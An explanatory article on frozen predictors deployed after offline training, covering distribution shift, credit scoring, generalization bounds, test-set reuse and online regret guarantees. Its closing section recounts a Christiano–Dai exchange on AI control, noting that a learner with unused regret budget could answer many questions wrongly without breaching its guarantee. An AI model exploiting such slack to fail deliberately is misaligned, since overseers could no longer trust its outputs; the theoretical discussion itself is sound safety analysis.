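# Offline training and deployment without further learning: when a predictor stays accurate after training ends

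## What does it mean to train a predictor once and then stop learning?

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and returns a guess, such as whether the borrower will repay. Training means choosing that function using past examples whose answers are known. Usually, training then stops, and the developers fix the function's parameters (the numbers inside it that training adjusts) and use it on new inputs for months or years. A predictor whose parameters no longer change is called a frozen predictor. Fitting one on a finite set of past data for use on all later data is called offline learning. Theorists also call this inductive learning, and practitioners call it batch learning. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, treats it as the default for the problems it covers. Its example is a cat detector built into a cat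 door, which is installed in a customer's home and, barring something extreme, never updated again.

In online learning, by contrast, the learner makes a prediction, sees the correct answer, and adjusts before the next case. If the world changes, the learner may recover after some mistakes. A frozen predictor can't adjust, so its accuracy in its fifth year of use depends on how closely that year's data resemble its training data.

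Classic FICO, a credit score that ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay, is a predictor that has stayed in use long after its training ended. For decades, American lenders had to supply this score to sell a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy home loans. The name covers three models, one for each national credit bureau, according to *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017) from the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). Goodman (2017), in *The Credit-Scoring Model Used for Mortgage Lending is Outdated*, quotes an Urban Institute review that dates the data behind the models to slightly different periods between 1995 and 2000. A borrower's score changes as the credit file changes, but the formula that computes it has stayed the same. Since September 2026, all approved lenders may use a newer score instead. Classic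 FICO remains acceptable, and FHFA's *Credit Scores* page, updated on October 2, 2026, gives no date for its retirement.

Borrowers changed considerably in the meantime. American student debt grew from under $100 billion in the late 1990s to $1.34 trillion in early 2017, according to the same Urban Institute review. Credit files of the 1990s grouped student loans with other instalment debt, so the formula could not have picked up anything specific about them. It is hard to say how much accuracy the formula lost as a result. FHFA (2022) found two newer models more accurate than Classic FICO, but those models also use rent and utility payments where available, so the difference does not measure the effect of ageing alone. In 2017 the agency had seen only marginal benefit in switching to the newer scores of that time, partly because Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's own underwriting systems, which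 also use income and assets, predicted default better than any score by itself.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, ran a more direct comparison on about 1.35 million loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, a fifth of which ended in default. They trained a model on ten facts about each loan and borrower, using only loans from before 2010, and then tested it on the next nine years of loans without updating it. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5. The frozen model averaged 0.608 over the nine years, while a model retrained every year on the previous three years of loans averaged 0.661. The frozen model's margin over chance was therefore about two thirds of the retrained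 model's.

Ageing may not explain the whole gap. The two models learned from different loans. The yearly schedule also lets the retrained model use the outcomes of December's loans in January, when a real lender would still be waiting for most of them.

### Three protocols

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, distinguishes three settings by what the learner may see after the training examples run out. Write $X_t$ for the $t$-th input and $Y_t$ for its correct answer, and suppose the learner has received the first $n$ pairs. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong each prediction is. For a yes-or-no prediction, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a predicted probability, a common choice is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A lender who gives a borrower a 10%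 chance of default has a loss of $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$ if the borrower defaults and $0.01$ if not.

In the offline protocol the learner gets nothing more to learn from. It settles on one function $f_n$, and the quantity to keep small is the average future loss of that function,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+m}\ell\big(f_n(X_t),\,Y_t\big),$$

for all large $m$. The subscript on $f_n$ stays the same however far into the future the sum runs.

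In the self-adaptive protocol the learner sees each later input but never its correct answer. The lender reads the new applications and hears nothing about how the loans turned out. It may still rework its function, and $f_{n,t-1}$ stands for the version it has built from the $n$ answered examples plus every input up to time $t-1$. The target is the average future loss of this moving function:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+m}\ell\big(f_{n,t-1}(X_t),\,Y_t\big).$$

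New inputs can be useful even without their answers. Suppose a lender notices that self-employed applicants have grown from a tenth of the total to four tenths. The lender can go back to the old loans, count each self-employed borrower four times as heavily and each salaried one two thirds as heavily, and refit the predictor without any new repayment records.

In the online protocol the correct answer arrives after every prediction. Training never ends, so nothing marks off a period of use, and the learner must keep small the average loss along the way,

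$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=0}^{m-1}\ell\big(f_t(X_{t+1}),\,Y_{t+1}\big),$$

where $f_t$ comes from the first $t$ answered examples. Theorists often compare the learner's total loss with that of the best fixed predictor in some comparison class, and call the difference regret. Either way the online sum grades a procedure for updating. The offline sum grades a single function, which has to be good on its own.

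Online learning requires someone to keep supplying correct answers forever, as Hanneke points out. In forecasting, the answers arrive on their own, since tomorrow's stock price will be known tomorrow. In lending, however, a thirty-year mortgage can take years to go bad, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Hanneke's definitions allow for this, because outside the online setting the later $Y_t$ may be hypothetical, used in the analysis even though nobody ever records them. A lender can therefore be running a frozen predictor with a poor average loss and not have the records that would reveal it.

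Yearly retraining, as in Rahman and Tabassum's comparison, falls between offline and online learning. The model learns from new answers in batches and is frozen between them. So for nearly every system in use, it matters how long a frozen predictor stays accurate, whether it is frozen for a month, a year or, like Classic FICO, a quarter of a century.

A deployed language model is a mixed case because its weights (parameters) are fixed, but its behaviour can still adapt to the new text it reads before each prediction, which sometimes includes corrections of its earlier answers.

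The word "offline" also has a meaning in one strand of learning theory that is unrelated to frozen predictors. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) credits it to Ben-David and colleagues, who in 1997 studied a learner that is given the whole sequence of inputs before it starts predicting but still gets its corrections one at a time. According to *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026), theorists have since renamed this setting transductive online learning.

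### Risk, and what the data source must be like

The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a new example from a stated distribution $P$:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Suppose 90% of a lender's applicants are salaried and 10% are self-employed, and its model misjudges 5% of the salaried and 30% of the self-employed. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the model's risk is $0.9\times 0.05+0.1\times 0.30=0.075$. The same model has a different risk at a bank with different customers, so any figure for a predictor's risk must come with a stated distribution of inputs.

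Most of the theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from a single unchanging distribution. Loan applications would be i.i.d. if each came at random from one fixed pool of borrowers, with no link between one borrower's repayment and another's. A factory closure that ruins fifty borrowers at once breaks the independence, and an advertising campaign that attracts younger applicants changes the distribution.

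Hanneke notes that under i.i.d. data, the long-run average loss of a frozen predictor equals its risk. This follows from the law of large numbers, since the average loss over many independent draws from one distribution converges to the expected loss. The lender above would therefore misjudge close to 7.5% of its later applicants over a long enough run.

Without an assumption like this, the average may never converge. Suppose booms and slumps alternate, each lasting twice as long as the one before, and a frozen model errs on 5% of applicants in a boom and 20% in a slump. With the same number of applicants every year, its running average keeps rising to 15% by the end of each slump and falling back towards 10% by the end of each boom. Hanneke therefore scores a learner by the limit superior, the highest level that the average keeps returning to, which is 15% here.

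A weaker condition than i.i.d. is that the data come from a stationary process, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. Formally, any run of $k$ consecutive examples has the same joint distribution wherever in time the run begins. The examples may depend on one another, as when a slump causes a thousand borrowers to default together, provided that slumps are as likely in one decade as in the next. Every i.i.d. source is stationary, but the source with ever longer booms is not, because the length of a boom depends on when it occurs.

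### Ways in which the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a predictor receives in use. Shift that builds up gradually is usually called drift. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) traces the vocabulary to work by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues in 2009 and a taxonomy by Moreno-Torres and colleagues in 2012. Usage has always varied, and some writers have used "concept shift" for all kinds of distribution shift.

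Under covariate shift, the inputs (covariates) change in frequency while the correct answer to each input stays the same. If the lender's self-employed applicants grow from 10% to 40% of the total, and every kind of applicant remains as likely to repay as before, the frozen model's risk doubles to $0.6\times 0.05+0.4\times 0.30=0.15$.

In label shift, the share of each answer changes while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. For example, defaults might rise from 10% to 20% of loans while defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. This changes what a lender should conclude from a given application. If a profile is twice as common among defaulters as among repayers, an applicant who fits it has an 18% chance of default at the old default rate and a 33% chance at the new one. A frozen model that still predicts 18% will underestimate the risk for applicants who fit that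 profile.

Concept shift means that the correct answer to the same input changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the typical cause in lending. If a recession raises the model's error rate on salaried applicants from 5% to 15%, the risk rises from 7.5% to 16.5% even though the same kinds of people apply.

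These categories are not always easy to separate in practice. The same work gives the example of covariate shift from rising wages, which slowly undermine a model that judges borrowers by income. But if prices rise along with wages, a borrower who earns $40,000 is a greater risk than before, so the answer for the same input has changed too. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down where the later inputs do not overlap with the training inputs. For example, if a borrower has a kind of loan that nobody held in 1997, the lender has no answer from 1997 to compare with the current one.

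What a learner can do about a shift depends on its protocol. A self-adaptive learner can detect covariate shift because the inputs change. It can also detect label shift from the inputs if it can assume that nothing else has changed. Suppose the old model flags 70% of defaulters and 20% of repayers. If 10% of borrowers default, it flags 25% of applicants. If the flagged share rises to 30%, the default rate $p$ must satisfy $0.7p+0.2(1-p)=0.3$, so $p=0.2$. The lender can calculate this before any new loan goes bad. Concept shift, however, may not change the inputs at all. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a world in which all cats become dogs overnight and all dogs become cats, while the pictures stay the same. A learner that sees only the pictures cannot detect the change. Similarly, if good and bad risks traded places, a lender would need repayment records to find out, because the applications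 would look the same.

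## What is guaranteed when later data come from the same source as the training data?

Under i.i.d. data, a frozen predictor's long-run average loss equals its risk, $R$. Measuring $R$ directly would take infinitely many examples, but a developer can estimate it by averaging the predictor's loss on a held-out test set, which contains examples kept out of training. Learning theory provides bounds on how far this estimate is likely to be from $R$.

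### One predictor and a fresh test set

Let $\hat R$ be the average loss on $n$ fresh i.i.d. examples, and suppose each loss lies between 0 and 1. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that limits the chance of a large gap between $\hat R$ and $R$. The proof takes any number $\lambda>0$ and uses the fact that $\hat R-R\ge t$ exactly when $e^{\lambda(\hat R-R)}\ge e^{\lambda t}$. A positive quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its expectation divided by that level (Markov's inequality), so

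$$P(\hat R-R\ge t)\le e^{-\lambda t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(\hat R-R)}\big].$$

Because the losses are independent, the expectation splits into a product of $n$ factors, one for each example. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8n^2)}$. The right-hand side is then at most $e^{-\lambda t+\lambda^2/(8n)}$, which is smallest at $\lambda=4nt$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$. The same argument limits gaps in the other direction, and adding the two gives

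$$P\big(|\hat R-R|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The right-hand side equals a chosen failure probability $\delta$ when $t=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is $\sqrt{3.69/20{,}000}\approx 0.0136$, or about 1.4 percentage points. A lender whose model misjudges 750 of 10,000 held-out borrowers can be 95% confident that the model's risk is between 6.1% and 8.9%.

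Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. A margin of one percentage point in either direction takes about 18,400. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* gives roughly 15,000 because it bounds the gap in only one direction. Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, a predictor that errs half the time. For an error rate near 7.5%, the usual normal approximation gives a smaller margin, about 0.5 points, on the same 10,000 borrowers.

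### Choosing among many candidates

The training examples can't simply double as a test set, because training selects a predictor for doing well on them. If 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, it is more likely than not that someone gets ten heads without any special skill. Similarly, a predictor chosen from many candidates may owe part of its low training error to luck.

The remedy is to require that the estimate be close for every candidate at once. Suppose the developer lists $N$ candidates before seeing any data. For each one, the chance of a gap of $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. So the chance of a large gap anywhere on the list is at most $2Ne^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every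 candidate,

$$|\hat R-R|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Princeton University's lecture notes *Basics of generalization theory* prove a version of this bound with a looser constant. The bound holds for every candidate on the list at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks.

The margin depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so the list can be enormous. For example, 100-bit descriptions can distinguish $N=2^{100}$ predictors, for which $\ln N$ is about 69.3. With $n=100{,}000$ training examples, the margin at 95% confidence is $\sqrt{73.0/200{,}000}\approx 0.019$, or 1.9 percentage points. For a single predictor chosen in advance, it would be 0.4 points.

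The bound also limits how much worse the chosen predictor can be than the best one on the list. The chosen predictor's risk may be 1.9 points above its training error, and the best one may have been passed over because its training error was 1.9 points above its risk. In the worst case, the lender's model is 3.8 points worse than the best available.

### VC dimension

Most classes of predictors are infinite because a parameter can take any value in a range, so $\ln N$ is infinite too. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting patterns of answers instead of predictors. Two predictors that give the same yes-or-no answers on every example in a sample make the same errors there, so they count as one for that sample. The growth function $m(n)$ is the largest number of different patterns a class can produce on $n$ points.

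A linear predictor on a plane draws a straight line and answers "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. There are infinitely many such lines, but three points have only eight possible patterns of answers. Lines can produce all eight if the points don't lie in a row. Four points have sixteen patterns, and lines can produce at most fourteen. If the points are the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of a class of predictors is the size of the largest set of points on which it can produce every pattern. It is 3 for lines in a plane and, more generally, $d+1$ for linear predictors with $d$ inputs.

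Beyond that number of points, the growth function stops doubling with each new point and rises only polynomially. For lines it is $n^2-n+2$. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech give the resulting bound as

$$P\Big(\sup_f|\hat R(f)-R(f)|>\epsilon\Big)\le 4\,m(2n)\,e^{-\epsilon^2n/8},$$

where the supremum takes in every predictor in the class. The count uses $2n$ points because the proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. With 100,000 training examples, lines can divide 200,000 points in about 40 billion ways, and the margin comes to 4.8 points. This is a looser bound than the finite one, but it covers infinitely many predictors and holds for every distribution.

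### Why developers test large neural networks instead

For large neural networks, these bounds are usually useless. The Princeton notes consider rounding each of a network's $k$ parameters to an 8-bit number, which leaves $2^{8k}$ possible networks. With a million parameters, which is small today, the union bound would require about seven billion training examples for a margin of two percentage points. With 50,000 examples, the margin would be over 700 points, so the bound would guarantee nothing, since an error rate can't exceed 100%. VC dimension doesn't help either, because large networks can fit even random answers to large sets of examples. Yet Dive into Deep Learning points out that these networks often predict well after training on thousands of examples.

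A cleverer count may not solve the problem either. The Princeton notes describe an example by Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) in which a few coordinates of each input indicate the correct answer and the rest are noise. The trained predictor uses the signal but also fits the noise in its training examples. This fitted noise makes little difference on new inputs, so the risk is low. Reversing the noise in every training example gives a sample that was just as likely to occur, and training on it produces a second predictor with equally low risk. But the second predictor gets the original training examples wrong, because the noise it fitted points the opposite way. Any bound that covers every predictor training might have produced must cover this one too, so it must allow for a large gap between risk and error on the training examples.

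Developers therefore rely on a held-out test. A frozen network is a single predictor, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it in the same way however many parameters it has. The developer needs only test examples that played no part in building the network and come from the distribution it will be used on.

### Why the guarantee has no expiry date

The margin depends on the number of test examples, and neither the date nor the number of later uses appears in it. Under i.i.d. data,

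$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X_t),Y_t)\big]=R\quad\text{for every later } t.$$

The predictor's expected loss is the same on the millionth use as on the first because both are draws from the same distribution. Stopping training therefore doesn't make the predictor worse, though further learning might improve it. The average loss over many uses will also stay close to $R$. For a million later uses, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.14 points. Adding the 1.4-point margin from the test, the lender can expect the average loss over those uses to be within about 1.5 points of the test error, with probability at least 90%.

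The 5% failure probability comes from the random draw of the test set. If the lender happened to draw unusually easy cases, it will underestimate the model's risk for as long as the model is in use.

A frozen predictor's risk can therefore rise only if the distribution changes. If Classic FICO has become less accurate since the 1990s, it is because borrowers and their credit files have changed.

### What an average leaves out

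A model with low risk can still predict poorly for some inputs, so its overall error rate guarantees nothing about any one input. The lender's model in the earlier example had an overall error rate of 7.5% but misjudged 30% of self-employed applicants. Of 10,000 held-out borrowers, about 1,000 would be self-employed, and the margin for that group's error rate is 4.3 percentage points. For a group with only ten members in the test set, the margin is 43 percentage points.

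Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a predictor makes no errors in 10,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003. So at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be close to 3 in 10,000, or about 300 failures in a million uses. In general, the upper limit after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$, because $\ln 20\approx 3$. A developer would need about three million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that failures occur less than once in a million uses.

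An error rate also counts every failure equally. A lender could measure losses in dollars instead, but the margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If a single loan can lose up to $200,000, a test on 10,000 loans leaves a margin of about $2,700 per loan, which may well exceed the profit per loan.

### When the test set has guided the choice

The guarantee for a single predictor fails if the test set influenced which predictor the developer chose. Some kinds of influence are easy to correct for. For example, if a developer fixes 1,000 models before testing and reports the best test score, the union bound with $N=1{,}000$ gives a margin of 2.3 percentage points on 10,000 examples.

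Feedback can do much more damage. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 predictors that guess at random on a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally common. By luck, each gets slightly more or slightly less than half of the test set right. The developer reverses the answers of those below 50% and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Each predictor now agrees with the test answers slightly more often than not, and combining these small leads raises the vote's test score to about 60%, but it is still right only half the time on new examples. The union bound allows for this only if $N$ counts all $2^{1000}$ votes that the scores could have led to, which makes the margin almost 19 points.

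Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and many expected to find it wherever people reused a test set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, as clear evidence. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data during a competition, and the final ranking uses another part. According to the paper, comparing the two sets of scores often revealed significant overfitting.

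### The re-collected CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests

By 2019, CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, had been the main benchmarks for image classification for almost a decade, and researchers had compared model after model on the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran existing models on new test sets, which they built by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the same larger collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, with similar upload dates, and had crowd workers check the labels under the original instructions.

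Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could not explain these drops, since the margin of error for 10,000 images is only 1.4 points. Either the models had overfitted to the old test images, or the new images came from a different distribution despite the care taken.

Recht and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by comparing how much accuracy different models lost. On CIFAR-10 the newest models lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had produced gains specific to the old images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either benchmark.

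The way the team selected images, on the other hand, made a large difference. For each ImageNet photograph, the team recorded its selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agreed that it showed the labelled object. They assembled three test sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled:

| How the team chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
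|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Recht and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble with slightly harder images. But the first test set was meant to be no harder than the original, whose average frequency they measured as 0.71.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason the new ImageNet test set was harder. Recht's team had estimated each frequency from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. If eight out of ten workers accept a photograph from the raw Flickr pool, which contains many poor matches, its score may well be too high by chance. The same score is more likely to be accurate for an ImageNet photograph, because ImageNet's creators had already filtered out the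 poor matches. Matching the two sets on noisy scores therefore lets worse images into the new set. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. The correction also lowered the ImageNet slope from 1.1 to about 1.0, so newer models' gains on the original images still carried over in full to the new ones but were no longer larger there.

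*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) tested 315 models and attributed the drop to another difference between the two sets, the share of photographs that show several objects. A model can name one of those objects correctly and still be marked wrong. By the paper's count, about 48% of the new images have more than one valid label, against 16% of the originals. Accepting any valid label reduced the drop from 6–14 points to 0–11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. But the labels for the two sets came from different annotation projects. An earlier study by Shankar and colleagues checked 1,000 images from each set and found much closer shares, 34.4% and 30.0%, so multiple labels may explain less of the drop than the 2024 results suggest.

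Some of the drop could be due to when the photographs were taken. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) notes that all the original photographs date from before 2012, while some of the new ones are from 2012 to 2014, when photo sharing on social media was growing fast. The paper offers this explanation as a conjecture and doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

Most of the ImageNet drop therefore seems to come from how people selected and scored the images, and no study has fully explained the rest. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that test-set reuse could still have contributed a similar drop in accuracy for every model, which would leave their ranking unchanged. To rule that out, they needed a new test set that was i.i.d. with the old one.

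Kaggle has such test sets because it usually splits its test data at random. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, also 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions. Contrary to the 2014 paper's reading of Kaggle, it found little overfitting, typically less than one point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had faulty splits or very little data. One competition's public test set had only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people, and because recordings from the same person are not independent, the effective sample was much smaller than 4,000.

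The majority-vote trick shows that reusing a test set can be disastrous, but it usually isn't. One likely reason is that people who want a good model don't submit random guesses. Recht and colleagues also suggest that the models people do submit may be too similar for luck to make their scores differ much. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that overfitting is harder when there are many possible classes, as in ImageNet.

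Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much reported accuracy rises when developers deliberately use the test set to choose a model. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks, trying 30 random settings of the training procedure in each run. They compared the model that did best on the test set with the one they would have picked using separate validation data. Choosing by the test set raised reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with far fewer examples. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the same kind of model came first on every benchmark with either method. But random search doesn't use earlier scores, so a developer who adjusts each attempt based on the last one could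 inflate the result more.

Benchmarks have proved better at ranking models than at predicting their error rates. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes rankings that carry over from one dataset to another, while the accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. A lender could use a public benchmark to choose between two models, but would need to test the chosen one on its own applicants to estimate how often it will be wrong.

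For language models, even the rankings are less reliable. Their training data include large parts of the internet, where the test questions may also appear, and outsiders usually can't check. A model trained on the test questions is not independent of the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to its score. The essay's remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. That can make the ranking fairer, but estimating a model's error rate still requires questions that were not in its training data.

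## What is left of an online learning guarantee once updating stops?

The guarantees for a frozen predictor under i.i.d. data no longer hold when the distribution changes. Online learning guarantees hold for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary picks to cause as many mistakes as possible. But they depend on the learner receiving corrections, so they generally don't apply once the predictor is frozen, unless the data source is stable enough.

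Most of these guarantees limit regret. Write $\hat y_t$ for the learner's prediction at step $t$ and $H$ for the comparison class. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, define the regret over $T$ steps as

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)-\inf_{h\in H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(h(x_t),y_t).$$

If a lender misjudges 900 of 10,000 borrowers and the best of its candidate models would have misjudged 750, its regret is 150. Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019) point out in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* that when regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice. But the best fixed choice may still be poor. If every candidate misjudges at least 40% of borrowers, a learner with no regret may misjudge that many too.

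### The halving algorithm

Suppose a learner has $N$ candidate predictors for a yes-or-no question and knows that one of them is always right, but not which one. The halving algorithm keeps a list of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. When the correct answer arrives, it removes every candidate that was wrong.

Each time the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the listed candidates were wrong, so the list shrinks by at least half. After $M$ mistakes, at most $N/2^M$ candidates remain. The perfect candidate always stays on the list, so

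$$1\le \frac{N}{2^M},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M\le\log_2 N.$$

With a million candidates, the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, however long the sequence is. The proof doesn't use probability, so the inputs may drift, jump or depend on one another, provided that one candidate stays right throughout.

The bound is this small because the learner can use each correct answer to check how every candidate would have done. *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, contrasts this with problems where the learner finds out only how its own choice turned out. The learner may then have to try the options one at a time, and its regret can grow in proportion to $N$ instead of $\log N$. Lending is partly like this, because a lender can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

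### A switch at an unknown time

Suppose that, over 1,024 steps, a label is 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Candidate $s$ predicts 0 before step $s$ and 1 from step $s$ onwards. One of the 1,024 candidates must be right, so the halving algorithm makes at most $\log_2 1024=10$ mistakes.

If the steps come in order, the algorithm makes at most one mistake. Suppose the switch comes at step 501. At each earlier step, only one remaining candidate predicts 1, so the majority correctly predicts 0. At step 501 the majority still predicts 0 and is wrong. This mistake removes every candidate with a later switch, and those with earlier switches are already gone, so only candidate 501 remains. The algorithm would make all ten mistakes only if the questions came out of order. For example, the first question might be about step 512 and each later one about the midpoint of the remaining range,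 with the majority wrong every time.

Now suppose the developer freezes the learner after 500 zeros. Neither the learner nor any of the 524 remaining candidates has made a mistake. The developer might freeze candidate 1,024, which predicts 0 until the last step. If the switch comes at step 501, this predictor is wrong on each of the next 523 steps.

Freezing the majority vote of the 524 candidates would be safer. This vote predicts a switch about halfway through the remaining steps and makes at most 262 mistakes. No frozen predictor can guarantee fewer. If the switch comes at step 501, the label is 1 on all of the next 523 steps, and if it comes at step 1,024, the label is 0 on all of them. Each prediction is wrong in exactly one of these cases, so the two mistake counts add up to 523, and one of them must be at least 262.

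The perfect record could not have predicted this, because the steps come in time order and all the remaining candidates happen to agree on the first 500. If the data were i.i.d., 500 trials without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

The bound of ten mistakes limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. The online learner stops at one mistake because it sees the correct answer to step 501 before it predicts step 502. The frozen learner receives no corrections, so it repeats the same mistake. The bound on the total error of Solomonoff's universal predictor, an idealised learner that considers every computable pattern, also does not limit when the errors occur.

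### Late and occasional corrections

Many learners get their corrections late. Suppose that at step $t$ the learner has received the correct answers only up to step $t-25$. In the switch example it now makes 25 mistakes, from step 501 to step 525, before it receives the first correction from after the switch.

*Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) uses a general method for handling delays that Weinberger and Ordentlich published in 2002. For a delay of $d$ steps, the method runs $d$ copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy handles every $d$-th step and receives the feedback from one turn before its next. If the original learner's regret over $T$ steps is at most $R(T)$, the regret with delay is at most $d\,R(T/d)$. For the halving algorithm with 1,024 candidates and a delay of 25, this allows up to 250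 mistakes. The guarantee is empty if the delay is as long as the whole period of use, or if the learner is frozen, because no copy ever gets to use any feedback.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied online learning when feedback can be delayed without limit. Their example is using the observed results of smaller computations to predict the results of computations that are too large to run. They found that even an optimal forecaster's average regret might not go to zero in this setting.

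Corrections can also be occasional. If someone checks a randomly chosen tenth of the predictions, the learner can run the halving algorithm on those alone. It makes at most ten mistakes among the checked predictions, so on average it makes at most 100 mistakes overall. In the switch example it makes about ten on average, because the first check after the switch usually takes about ten predictions to arrive.

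### Can a learner use up its regret in training?

In an online discussion with Christiano, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that a learner that can make only a limited number of mistakes might make them all before anyone relies on it. Christiano wanted to use online guarantees to design safe AI systems. He had argued in *Online guarantees and AI control* that guarantees for a fixed distribution are almost impossible to apply rigorously in realistic cases, because the data a system receives after training normally differ from its training data.

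Dai considered a regret bound proportional to $\sqrt T$, which rises more and more slowly. If the bound is exactly $\sqrt T$, it is 1,000 after a million steps, and the next thousand steps raise it by only 0.5. A learner whose regret has already reached the bound can therefore incur almost no further regret over those steps, however the inputs change.

Christiano agreed with the reasoning but thought that no developer could bring a learner to that point. The developer would have to know the exact regret bound and search for inputs on which the model fails until they had found every mistake it could make. This is hard in the switch example because, after 500 zeros, only labels from later steps could narrow down the 524 remaining candidates, and those labels don't exist yet.

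Freezing would be harmless in that example if the learner had already made all ten mistakes, because only the perfect candidate would be left. When no candidate is perfect, reaching the bound offers a frozen learner less protection. The learner has settled on the candidate with the best record so far, but another may do better on later data, and a learner that kept updating could switch to it.

Dai then asked about a learner whose regret is still below its bound. If the gap is 1,000, the learner could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the guarantee. Christiano accepted this as well. He said a user who needed one good result might have to run the learner 1,001 times, but that would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training time.

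Christiano's answer makes sense for the use he had in mind, having one AI system repeatedly test another for robustness. A good long-run average is enough for the tester because no single test matters much. If the tester fails 10% of the time, the developer loses 10% of the tests, but this doesn't mean the tested model fails on 10% of its inputs. Christiano also suggested that developers could freeze a model that seemed good and then test it for much longer. Then the online guarantee covers the tester, which keeps receiving corrections, and the frozen model's reliability has to be established by the tests.

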